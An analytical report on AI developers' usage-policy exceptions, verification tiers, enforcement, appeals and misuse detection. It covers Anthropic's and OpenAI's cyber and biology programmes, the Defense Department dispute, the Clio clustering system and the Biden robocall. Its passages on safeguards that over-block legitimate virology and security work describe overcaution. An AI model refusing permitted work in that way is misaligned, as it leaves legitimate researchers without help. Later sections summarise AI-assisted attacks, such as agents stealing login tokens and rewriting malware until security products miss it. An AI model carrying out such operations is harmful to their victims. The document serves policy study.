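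Red Team Access requires much more. For example, a six-person company that tests retailers' websites qualifies for consideration if it can show one of several proofs in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. Otherwise, it must have existed for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

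The company must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee approval. While Anthropic considers the application, it gives the company Defense Access if the company qualifies.

Approval at first covers only an organisation's own systems, so a company that wants to work for retailers needs a second approval. In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude and review the results, and the retailer receives only the finished report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, because one verified company could then pass its access on to thousands of people whom nobody had checked.

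Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier of the programme, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working. The ban on denial-of-service attacks may make the programme stricter than the usage policy, whose exemption for authorised testing seems to let a retailer flood its own website to see how much traffic it can withstand. The programme has no such exemption.

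Monitoring continues after approval. By default, participants must let Anthropic retain their data and let people review automated safety flags. For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds the limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

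Anthropic can enforce the limit on users by counting accounts, but confirming that each target's owner has agreed to a test is harder. An in-house team confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not say that it inspects every permission. It still relies partly on the tester's word, though an organisation that has given its name and registration number has more to lose by lying.

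### Access for biologists

Anthropic made exceptions to its biological weapons safeguards well before it had a formal programme for granting them. In 2025, it allowed some users to work without the classifiers after staff manually reviewed their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with company policies.

Anthropic's current Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described it in September as an invitation-only trial for advanced researchers. By November, researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The program matters most for subjects that remained blocked on the public Fable 5, such as virology.

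The ban on biological and chemical weapons still applies to verified biologists. Anthropic also forbids altering a biological or chemical agent to make it more lethal, easier to transmit or harder to treat. The public policy exempts authorised security testing, and a website owner's permission is enough for most such tests. The policy's weapons section has no similar exemption, so a laboratory's permission would not make altering an agent in these ways acceptable.

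Access through one programme does not extend to the subjects covered by another. A hospital security team with Defense Access still faces the ordinary biology safeguards, so Anthropic can give the team a narrow exception without deciding whether to trust it with pathogens.

OpenAI restricts its biology exception to institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes checks on biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist without a suitable institution therefore has to use the standard version, even if they have good reasons for needing the exception.

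### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and add more tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use their most sensitive capabilities.

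The highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. It could also help users analyse compiled software without its source code, which defenders do to check whether an unfamiliar program is malicious. At first, OpenAI limited access to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

For the next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three levels:

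- The default version had the standard safeguards and suited general programming and office work.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access had more precise safeguards for verified defenders, who could use it for tasks such as malware analysis and checking patches.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber was the most permissive, and OpenAI combined it with stronger verification and controls on accounts.

Users at the middle level get the ordinary model with adjusted safeguards, while those at the highest level get a modified model. OpenAI has continued to make separate cyber models, including GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic compared with Mythos 5.2 in its benchmark results.

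OpenAI's main argument in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) is that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wants objective criteria, such as identity checks, and more automation. This would make decisions faster and more consistent, but an identity check mainly establishes who a user is. OpenAI also wants to use evidence about users' intentions and what they do with the model, which requires more judgement to assess.

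OpenAI warned that permissive models may come with limits on "zero data retention", which means it does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. It was especially concerned about people who use its models through another company's platform, because it may not be able to see who they are or what they want. Anthropic has imposed similar conditions. It has also accepted individuals for Defense Access since October, so the two companies' approaches have become more alike.

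### Uptake and wrongful blocks

The available figures show more about how many users the companies wanted to reach than about how well they choose them. OpenAI's figure of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams was a target for expansion. For Anthropic, the clearest figure concerns Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos for cyber defence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported in June that an expansion would bring the number of organisations to about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new members.

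Neither company's description of its cyber programme gives the number of applicants it rejected or how many of them were honest, so outsiders cannot work out the real figure corresponding to the 500 honest applicants in the example. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which reduces the harm of a mistaken rejection if they can provide better evidence.

According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises life sciences companies, Anthropic said that false alarms affected under 5% of sessions on average when Fable 5 launched. The later changes to the biology classifier reduced total switches to an older model by 67% on Claude.ai, but by only 17% on Claude Code and 7% on Anthropic's developer platform. The reductions were probably smaller on the last two because programmers there trigger the cyber safeguards more often than the biology ones.

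Benchmark results also suggest that the safeguards have little effect on most users. On a test of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene, since both products use the same underlying model. But the safeguards may block almost every important request from a virologist.

Anthropic warns verified users that its classifiers may still interrupt work that their tier allows, so approved testers can lose time to false alarms.

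### The dispute with the US Defense Department

Governments also want exceptions, and they can bargain for them in ways that small companies cannot. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over whether the department should be allowed to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose or whether two named uses should be excluded.

Anthropic had held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the department used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to support a wide range of military and intelligence work but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

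Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Government agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and a model could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. Anthropic therefore wanted the contract to exclude some uses that a court might find lawful.

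The department replied that it had no plans for either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. The objection was partly practical, since an officer might not know whether analysing a large set of messages counts as "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being "fully" autonomous. The officer would not want to ask a company in the middle of an operation.

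An "any lawful use" clause also leaves the customer largely free to interpret its own limits, at least until a court or Congress intervenes. Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that is open to interpretation and does not ban autonomous weapons. Government lawyers are usually the first to judge whether an operation is lawful.

The two sides did not agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage and similar threats. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

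OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and having its models independently direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits by running the models on its own cloud systems, keeping its safeguards in place and involving staff with security clearance. Critics pointed out that references to existing law might still allow surveillance with purchased data. Within days, OpenAI responded by announcing additional wording that prohibited deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information.

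Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Together, the rulings left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but able to work with other agencies. Both were interim, and neither court decided whether a supplier's named exclusions are better policy than a general permission.

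### What the present terms allow governments

Anthropic's November 2026 policy lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", but only if it judges the contract's own restrictions and safeguards to be adequate. For example, the public policy forbids battlefield management and weapons development, but a ministry's contract could permit some of that work. Anthropic still decides which uses to allow, an arrangement the Defense Department had objected to.

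Anthropic sets detailed prohibitions and relaxes them by contract, while OpenAI broadly restricts national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses and approves exceptions.

According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

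Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its highest level of cyber access, "in collaboration with the US government". Earlier in 2026, it also needed the government's approval before it could restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the export controls. Governments can therefore influence which other customers receive exceptions, as well as asking for exceptions themselves.

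### Who benefits from exceptions

Exceptions let a developer keep a strict rule for the public without making the model useless to specialists. Anthropic could block almost all biology at Fable 5's launch partly because it planned another route for researchers, but that route was not ready for most of them. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers after they learned that the model would redirect questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A developer that justifies a broad block by pointing to a future exception should tell honest users roughly when they can apply.

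The complaint that exceptions hide the real rules is much stronger for government contracts than for the cyber programme. Anthropic publishes the evidence testers need, the work each tier allows and the activities it always forbids, so outsiders can compare these terms with the public policy and object to them. A contract tailored to an intelligence agency may contain equally careful limits, but outsiders have to rely on the parties' descriptions. Publishing a list of permitted operations could help an adversary, but that risk does not explain why a developer should withhold the general categories of exceptions or the number of agencies that have them.

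The rules more visibly favour established organisations. A large bank will probably already have security certificates, managed devices and staff to complete the application. Anthropic has a good reason to require these controls, because they also protect everyone else if a thief targets the bank's account. But a company with six employees has to pay for them before it knows whether Anthropic will approve it, and an independent tester cannot apply for Red Team Access at all. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

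Anthropic opens Defense Access to individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, and lets small firms use alternative evidence for Red Team Access. OpenAI automates identity checks so that access depends less on knowing someone at the company. These measures help people who defend systems more than people who test them by attacking. Whether that difference is fair depends on how often independent testers need the blocked techniques, which is not clear from either company's programme description.

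Identity checks have a more basic limit, since someone can give their real name and still intend to misuse the model. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how users can also hide their location and what they are working on. One researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. The article does not show that this person passed a verification programme, but it shows why a developer cannot rely on account details alone.

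The developers reply that identity checks are only one layer of protection. Monitoring can reveal that an approved account is being used for something its owner never mentioned, and short-lived login keys give a thief less time to use a stolen one. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting such keys for Defense Access and require phishing-resistant logins, as it already does for the higher tiers.

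Monitoring can put a security tester's clients at risk, because the tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed, and a thief could exploit a copy stored on another company's servers. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in the customer's own systems and runs automated safety checks there. Until it is generally available, an organisation without an existing exemption must either go without the access it needs or let Anthropic store prompts that may reveal its clients' weaknesses.

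## Penalties, appeals and enforcement by other companies

A user loses one answer when a classifier wrongly blocks it, but may lose their work and a tool they rely on when a developer wrongly closes their account. Developers therefore have several steps between a flag and a ban, and they let users appeal. But they can take these steps only where they can see what users do, and many people use a model through another company or run it on their own computers.

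### From a flag to a penalty

Most cases begin with automated detection. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also mentions blocklists, user reports and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

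A flag doesn't have to lead to a penalty. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A biologist whose questions fall within the company's safety margin might trigger ten blocks in a day without breaking any rule.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when software flags possible violence, trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. For violations in general, OpenAI says only that its staff "may" review flagged content.

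| Company | When it acts | Possible penalties | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | It notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict them for repeated ones | Restrictions on generative AI products or the whole Google account | Link in the restriction notice |
| OpenAI | It has identified a violation | Warning, limits on sharing content, limited or terminated access | Email or customer support |
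| Anthropic | It suspects a violation | Warning, throttling (rationing use), suspension, termination | Form that requires logging in to the banned account |

Google requires the strongest evidence, but its penalty can also have the widest effects, because a Google account may hold someone's email and photographs. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and the user's record. It says it "may" give details and reasons, but a user who gets no reasons has to guess what to dispute.

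### Reports to the authorities

Closing an account does not stop someone from carrying out a violent plan. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI banned the account after human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the person had used a second account, despite its system for detecting banned users who return.

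The usage policy covered this conduct, and OpenAI enforced it on the account it found. The company later changed its standard for telling the police. Its criteria now allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today. Under the looser standard, OpenAI can report people who keep part of a plan to themselves, but it will probably also report people who would never have acted.

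OpenAI made more than 200 such reports in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company also announced a milder penalty. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks in 2026. One had said he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target, but he later told a newspaper he had been joking. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for such reports. Publishing one would give users notice of what could get them reported, though dangerous users would then also know what to leave out.

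Reports of child sexual abuse material rely on more exact tests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier for images not yet catalogued. Hash-matching leaves reviewers little to decide, but it can find only material that somebody has already identified.

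### Bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The earlier figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
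| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. Appeals rose by about the same factor, but overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. Some of the appeal decisions may also concern bans from the previous period.

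The number of wrongful bans could be far higher than 42,000, because only about 3.5 people appealed for every 100 bans. If the people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, Anthropic would have issued about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true figure is probably lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than people who run thousands of fake accounts.

Readers can also learn little about particular rules from the totals, because they combine breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Someone who signed up from an unsupported country is counted in the same way as someone who committed fraud.

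OpenAI's figures are not comparable. The company reports its moderation in the European Union under the Digital Services Act, a law on online services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it counts warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. A user who received only a warning would therefore appear in the figures as suspended.

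How quickly a company reviews an appeal matters to users who need their accounts for work. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of 10 business days, with more time for complex cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns of longer waits than normal, but says banned users can delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data.

Developers can correct an error faster when it affects many people. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) shows that the company identified the problem within an hour and restored most access by that evening, but did not finish repairing subscriptions and credits until the next morning. A single novelist whom a reviewer mistakes for a scammer does not cause a spike in complaints and has to go through the ordinary appeal process.

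### Arguing an appeal under each kind of rule

Suppose a voice service suspends two users. One cloned a man's voice without a recording of his consent. The other used a stock voice to read a script about a car crash and bail money, and the service suspects fraud.

The service can tell the first user exactly what is missing. If the man did consent, the user can send proof, and a second reviewer can check it in a few minutes. The second user has to show that the script is for a radio play. A letter from the producer would help, but a scammer could forge one, and an amateur writer may have no producer.

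Reviewers are also more likely to disagree about the script. Suppose each reviewer would independently ban 70% of borderline scripts like this one. Two reviewers would then reach the same decision only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a banned user would have a 30% chance of winning an appeal just because a different reviewer decided it. If each reviewer would ban 98% of users who lack proof of consent, two reviewers would agree about 96% of the time, and an appeal would rarely change the result. A high rate of successful appeals may therefore come from a vague rule as well as from careless reviewers.

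These advantages depend on how precise the rule is, not on its scope. For example, a customer accused of breaking Anthropic's general ban on training other models without authorisation can respond by producing the authorisation.

General rules give a developer more freedom to act against harmful conduct that no specific clause covers. OpenAI has even more freedom because it reserves the right to withhold access. A user appealing a decision based on that right has few arguments to make, because the dispute is about whether OpenAI's concern is reasonable.

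A warning makes a penalty fairer because it tells the user what the company objects to. A user who does it again is ignoring a clear instruction. Google comes closest to this approach by linking restrictions to repeated violations. But a developer can't wait for a second attempt if the first might kill someone, so it has to suspend the user and offer a quick review.

### How the terms divide responsibility

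In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered the same questions, and an adjudicator helped them resolve disagreements.

All six sets of terms made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the model produced. All six companies could suspend or terminate accounts for violations, but none gave clear criteria for choosing between the two. Only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered human intervention in those decisions.

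Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot control an output the way they control a prompt. The company chose the training data, built the model and added hidden instructions. In OpenAI's early tests, for example, GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Under terms like these, a customer would be responsible for that output even though they had done nothing to cause it.

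The objection is weaker for what users do with an output. If a user asks for a polite payment reminder and sends it to people who owe nothing, the user's decision makes it fraud. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for their purposes and for what they choose to publish or send, and developers responsible for violations produced in response to ordinary prompts that did not call for them. Exact rules would make this division easier to apply, since users could at least recognise a forbidden output.

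Pandit and colleagues argue that the current terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. They analysed the wording of contracts, so their study does not measure how often companies penalise users for outputs they did not ask for.

### What companies disclose about enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public, including how a company enforces its usage policy and how often. IBM scored 95, so it missed at most five indicators, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic received credit on every indicator that OpenAI did, except those for a bug bounty and a data retention policy, so OpenAI did not outscore Anthropic on either enforcement indicator.

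The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models, which makes ban counts harder to interpret. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans might reflect more misuse, better detection or far more people opening accounts. Outsiders would need figures on total accounts and detected violations to tell these apart.

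### Enforcement through cloud providers and apps

Anthropic's policy also binds customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and the people who use those customers' products. A scammer's request might pass through an app company and a cloud provider before it reaches Claude. The app company may know the scammer's name and payment card, while Anthropic may see only requests from the app.

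Anthropic warns API customers based on violations across their entire account. If one of an app's 10,000 users writes phishing messages, Anthropic warns the app company, which has to find that user. If the company can't find the user and Anthropic suspends the account, the other 9,999 users lose the service too. App companies therefore have good reason to keep their own records and write their own rules.

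Cloud providers that host models from many developers have a harder task, as Klyman warned about Amazon. Applying the strictest version of every rule to all models would simplify enforcement, but it would stop a candidate from using Claude for an honest election leaflet, which Anthropic allows, because OpenAI forbids political campaigning. If the provider enforced only the rules that all developers share, it would ignore OpenAI's ban even for OpenAI's models.

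General rules against fraud or child abuse are easier for providers to enforce because almost every developer has them. A narrow rule, such as the one for Prompt-to-Voice, applies to one developer's feature, so a provider has to write a separate check or leave enforcement to the developer.

Copies of the rules can also become outdated. The documentation of Databricks, a data and AI platform, includes a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's policy. A customer relying on it might not realise that OpenAI has since extended its human review rule from high-stakes decisions to high-stakes actions.

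### Open weights and what licences can still do

When people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no account to suspend and usually no way to see misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%) had a usage policy mentioned in the card or licence.

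This share would roughly double, to 40.4%, if it included the usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues did not count that policy because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so a user who downloads Qwen under a standard open-source licence might never learn that it exists.

Even a user who has read such a policy may not be bound by it. Chae and colleagues explain that a standard open-source licence grants permission under copyright law and does not require the user to agree to anything. A usage policy that adds restrictions generally needs the user's consent, and American courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely links to. The Apache 2.0 licence, the most common in the sample, grants broad rights without conditions on use, so a separate policy that forbids fraud conflicts with it.

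Developers can avoid this conflict by writing the restrictions into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama. They can ask users to accept it before downloading the model and require anyone who redistributes or adapts the model to pass on the same terms. If a user breaks them, the developer can end the user's permission and sue for breach of contract. Suing for copyright infringement may be harder, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

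Licence terms may keep a bank from building its helpline on a model if they forbid that use. But the people who called McCaw would have had no reason to care about a licence, and the developer would have had trouble finding them.

Chae and colleagues propose standard templates for usage policies and licences designed for open-weight models. They also want developers to publish a "safety card" that states which earlier models influenced a new one, how its developer trained it to behave safely and how it performed in tests. Templates would make it easier for cloud providers to deal with many different policies. However, the proposals are untested, and better documents would not let developers see how their models are used on other people's machines.

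### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request, and in information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The Act does not require providers to publish either in full, and it exempts most models released under free and open-source licences from these requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

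These duties concern disclosure. A provider that documents a ban on fraud does not breach Article 53 by failing to suspend fraudsters. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Enforcing a usage policy may be one way to reduce a risk, but the Act does not require account bans or a particular appeals system.

For the services it covers, the DSA requires the transparency reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish and lets users challenge certain moderation decisions, first with the company and then through out-of-court dispute settlement. OpenAI's report covers services including ChatGPT, its search feature and its developer forum. Anthropic reports only on the parts of Claude.ai that it considers within the law's scope, so two users with similar complaints may have different rights under the law.

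Contracts can also limit what customers tell regulators. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. A company that noticed a dangerous new use of Mistral's model, but had no legal duty to report it, could break its contract by telling a regulator.

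## How new misuse is noticed and whether existing rules covered it

Someone has to notice a new kind of misuse before a developer can apply an existing rule to it or write a new one. Victims often find it hard to report. Angie McCaw would first have had to find out which company's tool had produced her brother's voice, and she may never have dealt with that company.

### Reports and investigations

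Developers ask people to report problems. Anthropic, for example, gives users an email address for safety problems and jailbreaks, and pays people who find weaknesses in its classifiers. These channels suit people who already use Claude and can recognise a problem.

Anthropic also employs investigators, who get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. They work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and products.

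An investigator can compare many accounts over several weeks, which a classifier reading a single exchange cannot do. But investigators need initial leads, and a classifier trained on known harms mostly produces leads about those harms.

### Grouping conversations without preset categories

In 2024 Anthropic described a way to look for misuse without first listing what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how the system works:

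1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted done.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The software arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. An analyst can then browse them and, for example, colour each group by how often Claude refused.

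In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found one group in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's policy, so a classifier that judged each one separately would have had nothing to flag. But the accounts turned out to be automated and coordinated, which did break the policy. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role-play. Anthropic removed both networks.

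Anthropic also ran Clio at times when unfamiliar misuse seemed more likely. It did so after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop, and in the months before that year's US election. For the election, a model first picked out conversations about American politics and Clio then grouped them. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Its policy at the time already prohibited this, so a search meant to find unknown harms mainly found breaches of a known rule. (Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on campaigning the following year.)

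Clio can also show where classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain the kind of personal details that appear in attempts to track someone. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

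A model assigned the ratings, so they reflect what that model classes as worrying. Clio can put an unfamiliar use in a separate group, but someone still has to recognise that the use is harmful.

Rare misuse is harder to find. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a month and an analyst runs Clio on a random 100,000. A new scam found in 200 of the 10 million would appear about twice in the sample, too rarely to form a group. Analysing all 10 million would cost about $4,900 at the 2024 price, but Clio might still put the scam in a group labelled "writing phone scripts". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

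For its published research, Anthropic discards groups that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. It keeps these groups in safety investigations, where a small number of authorised staff can link results back to individual accounts. It takes no automatic action based on a group alone, because some members may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has since used Clio to study which kinds of work people do with Claude.

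### What is new in recent threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, influence operations and biological misuse. Most of the crimes in its cyber cases are familiar. Criminals stole customer records and threatened to publish them unless paid, and spies read diplomats' email.

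The speed and scale were less familiar. A suspected member of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another operator took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report showed that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

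A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite it until none did. Attackers have always modified their tools after detection, but defenders could previously count on this taking time.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared the users' actions against ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. All 13,873 actions matched a category in the catalogue.

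This result is weaker evidence against novelty than it looks, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to use the catalogue and then assigned actions to its categories. They also found that the catalogue has entries for stealing passwords and for moving from one computer to another, but none for an AI agent that decides by itself which step to take next.

The most dangerous user in the data, a group that ran an espionage campaign in 2025, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk users used more. The group differed in how it combined them, with Claude carrying out most of the operation. Like the catalogue, a policy that lists individual acts can cover every step without describing what makes the whole operation unusual. This matters less for the policy, because forbidding the steps is enough to forbid the operation.

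In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google had reached much the same conclusion that January, but in November it described experimental malware that used a language model to rewrite its own code while running. Models have improved greatly since then, so these reports are weaker evidence about misuse today.

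Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are among the most notable it has found and are not typical misuse. If anything, this selection should exaggerate how much misuse is new, so it is more striking that so many of the cases are old kinds of crime.

The choice between narrow and general rules depends partly on how much new misuse consists of old crimes committed by new means. If most of it is theft, fraud or spying, a rule that names the harm will usually cover it. Four well-known incidents show how this worked in practice. They can be compared by asking whether a rule already forbade the conduct, whether a safeguard detected it, whether anyone enforced the rule, and what text changed afterwards.

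### The cloned Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to skip Tuesday's vote and save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, puts the number of calls at 9,581. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a street magician made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs' software. Kramer arranged for the calls to display the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

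After the call, ElevenLabs wrote that its terms already prohibited using the platform to impersonate or harm others. The company allowed clones of politicians' voices for humour or mockery if listeners could clearly tell they were hearing a parody, but a call designed to keep people from voting would not have qualified.

ElevenLabs' safeguards did not stop the magician from making the clone, and its public detection tool did not flag the audio. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in Bloomberg that the tool gave a recording of the call a 2% chance of being synthetic or coming from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed the noise and silence from the recording and compared short segments with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When the journalists ran Pindrop's cleaned version through the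 same ElevenLabs tool, the figure rose to 84%.

ElevenLabs suspended the account within a week of the calls, according to a person familiar with the matter, but the primary was already over. The company could trace audio to the account that had made it, but someone else had to alert it to the audio first.

In February 2024, ElevenLabs introduced a "no-go voices" safeguard against cloning the voices of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with the United States and Britain. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* says the company revised its rules before that November's US election to ban all political campaigning and any imitation of candidates or elected officials.

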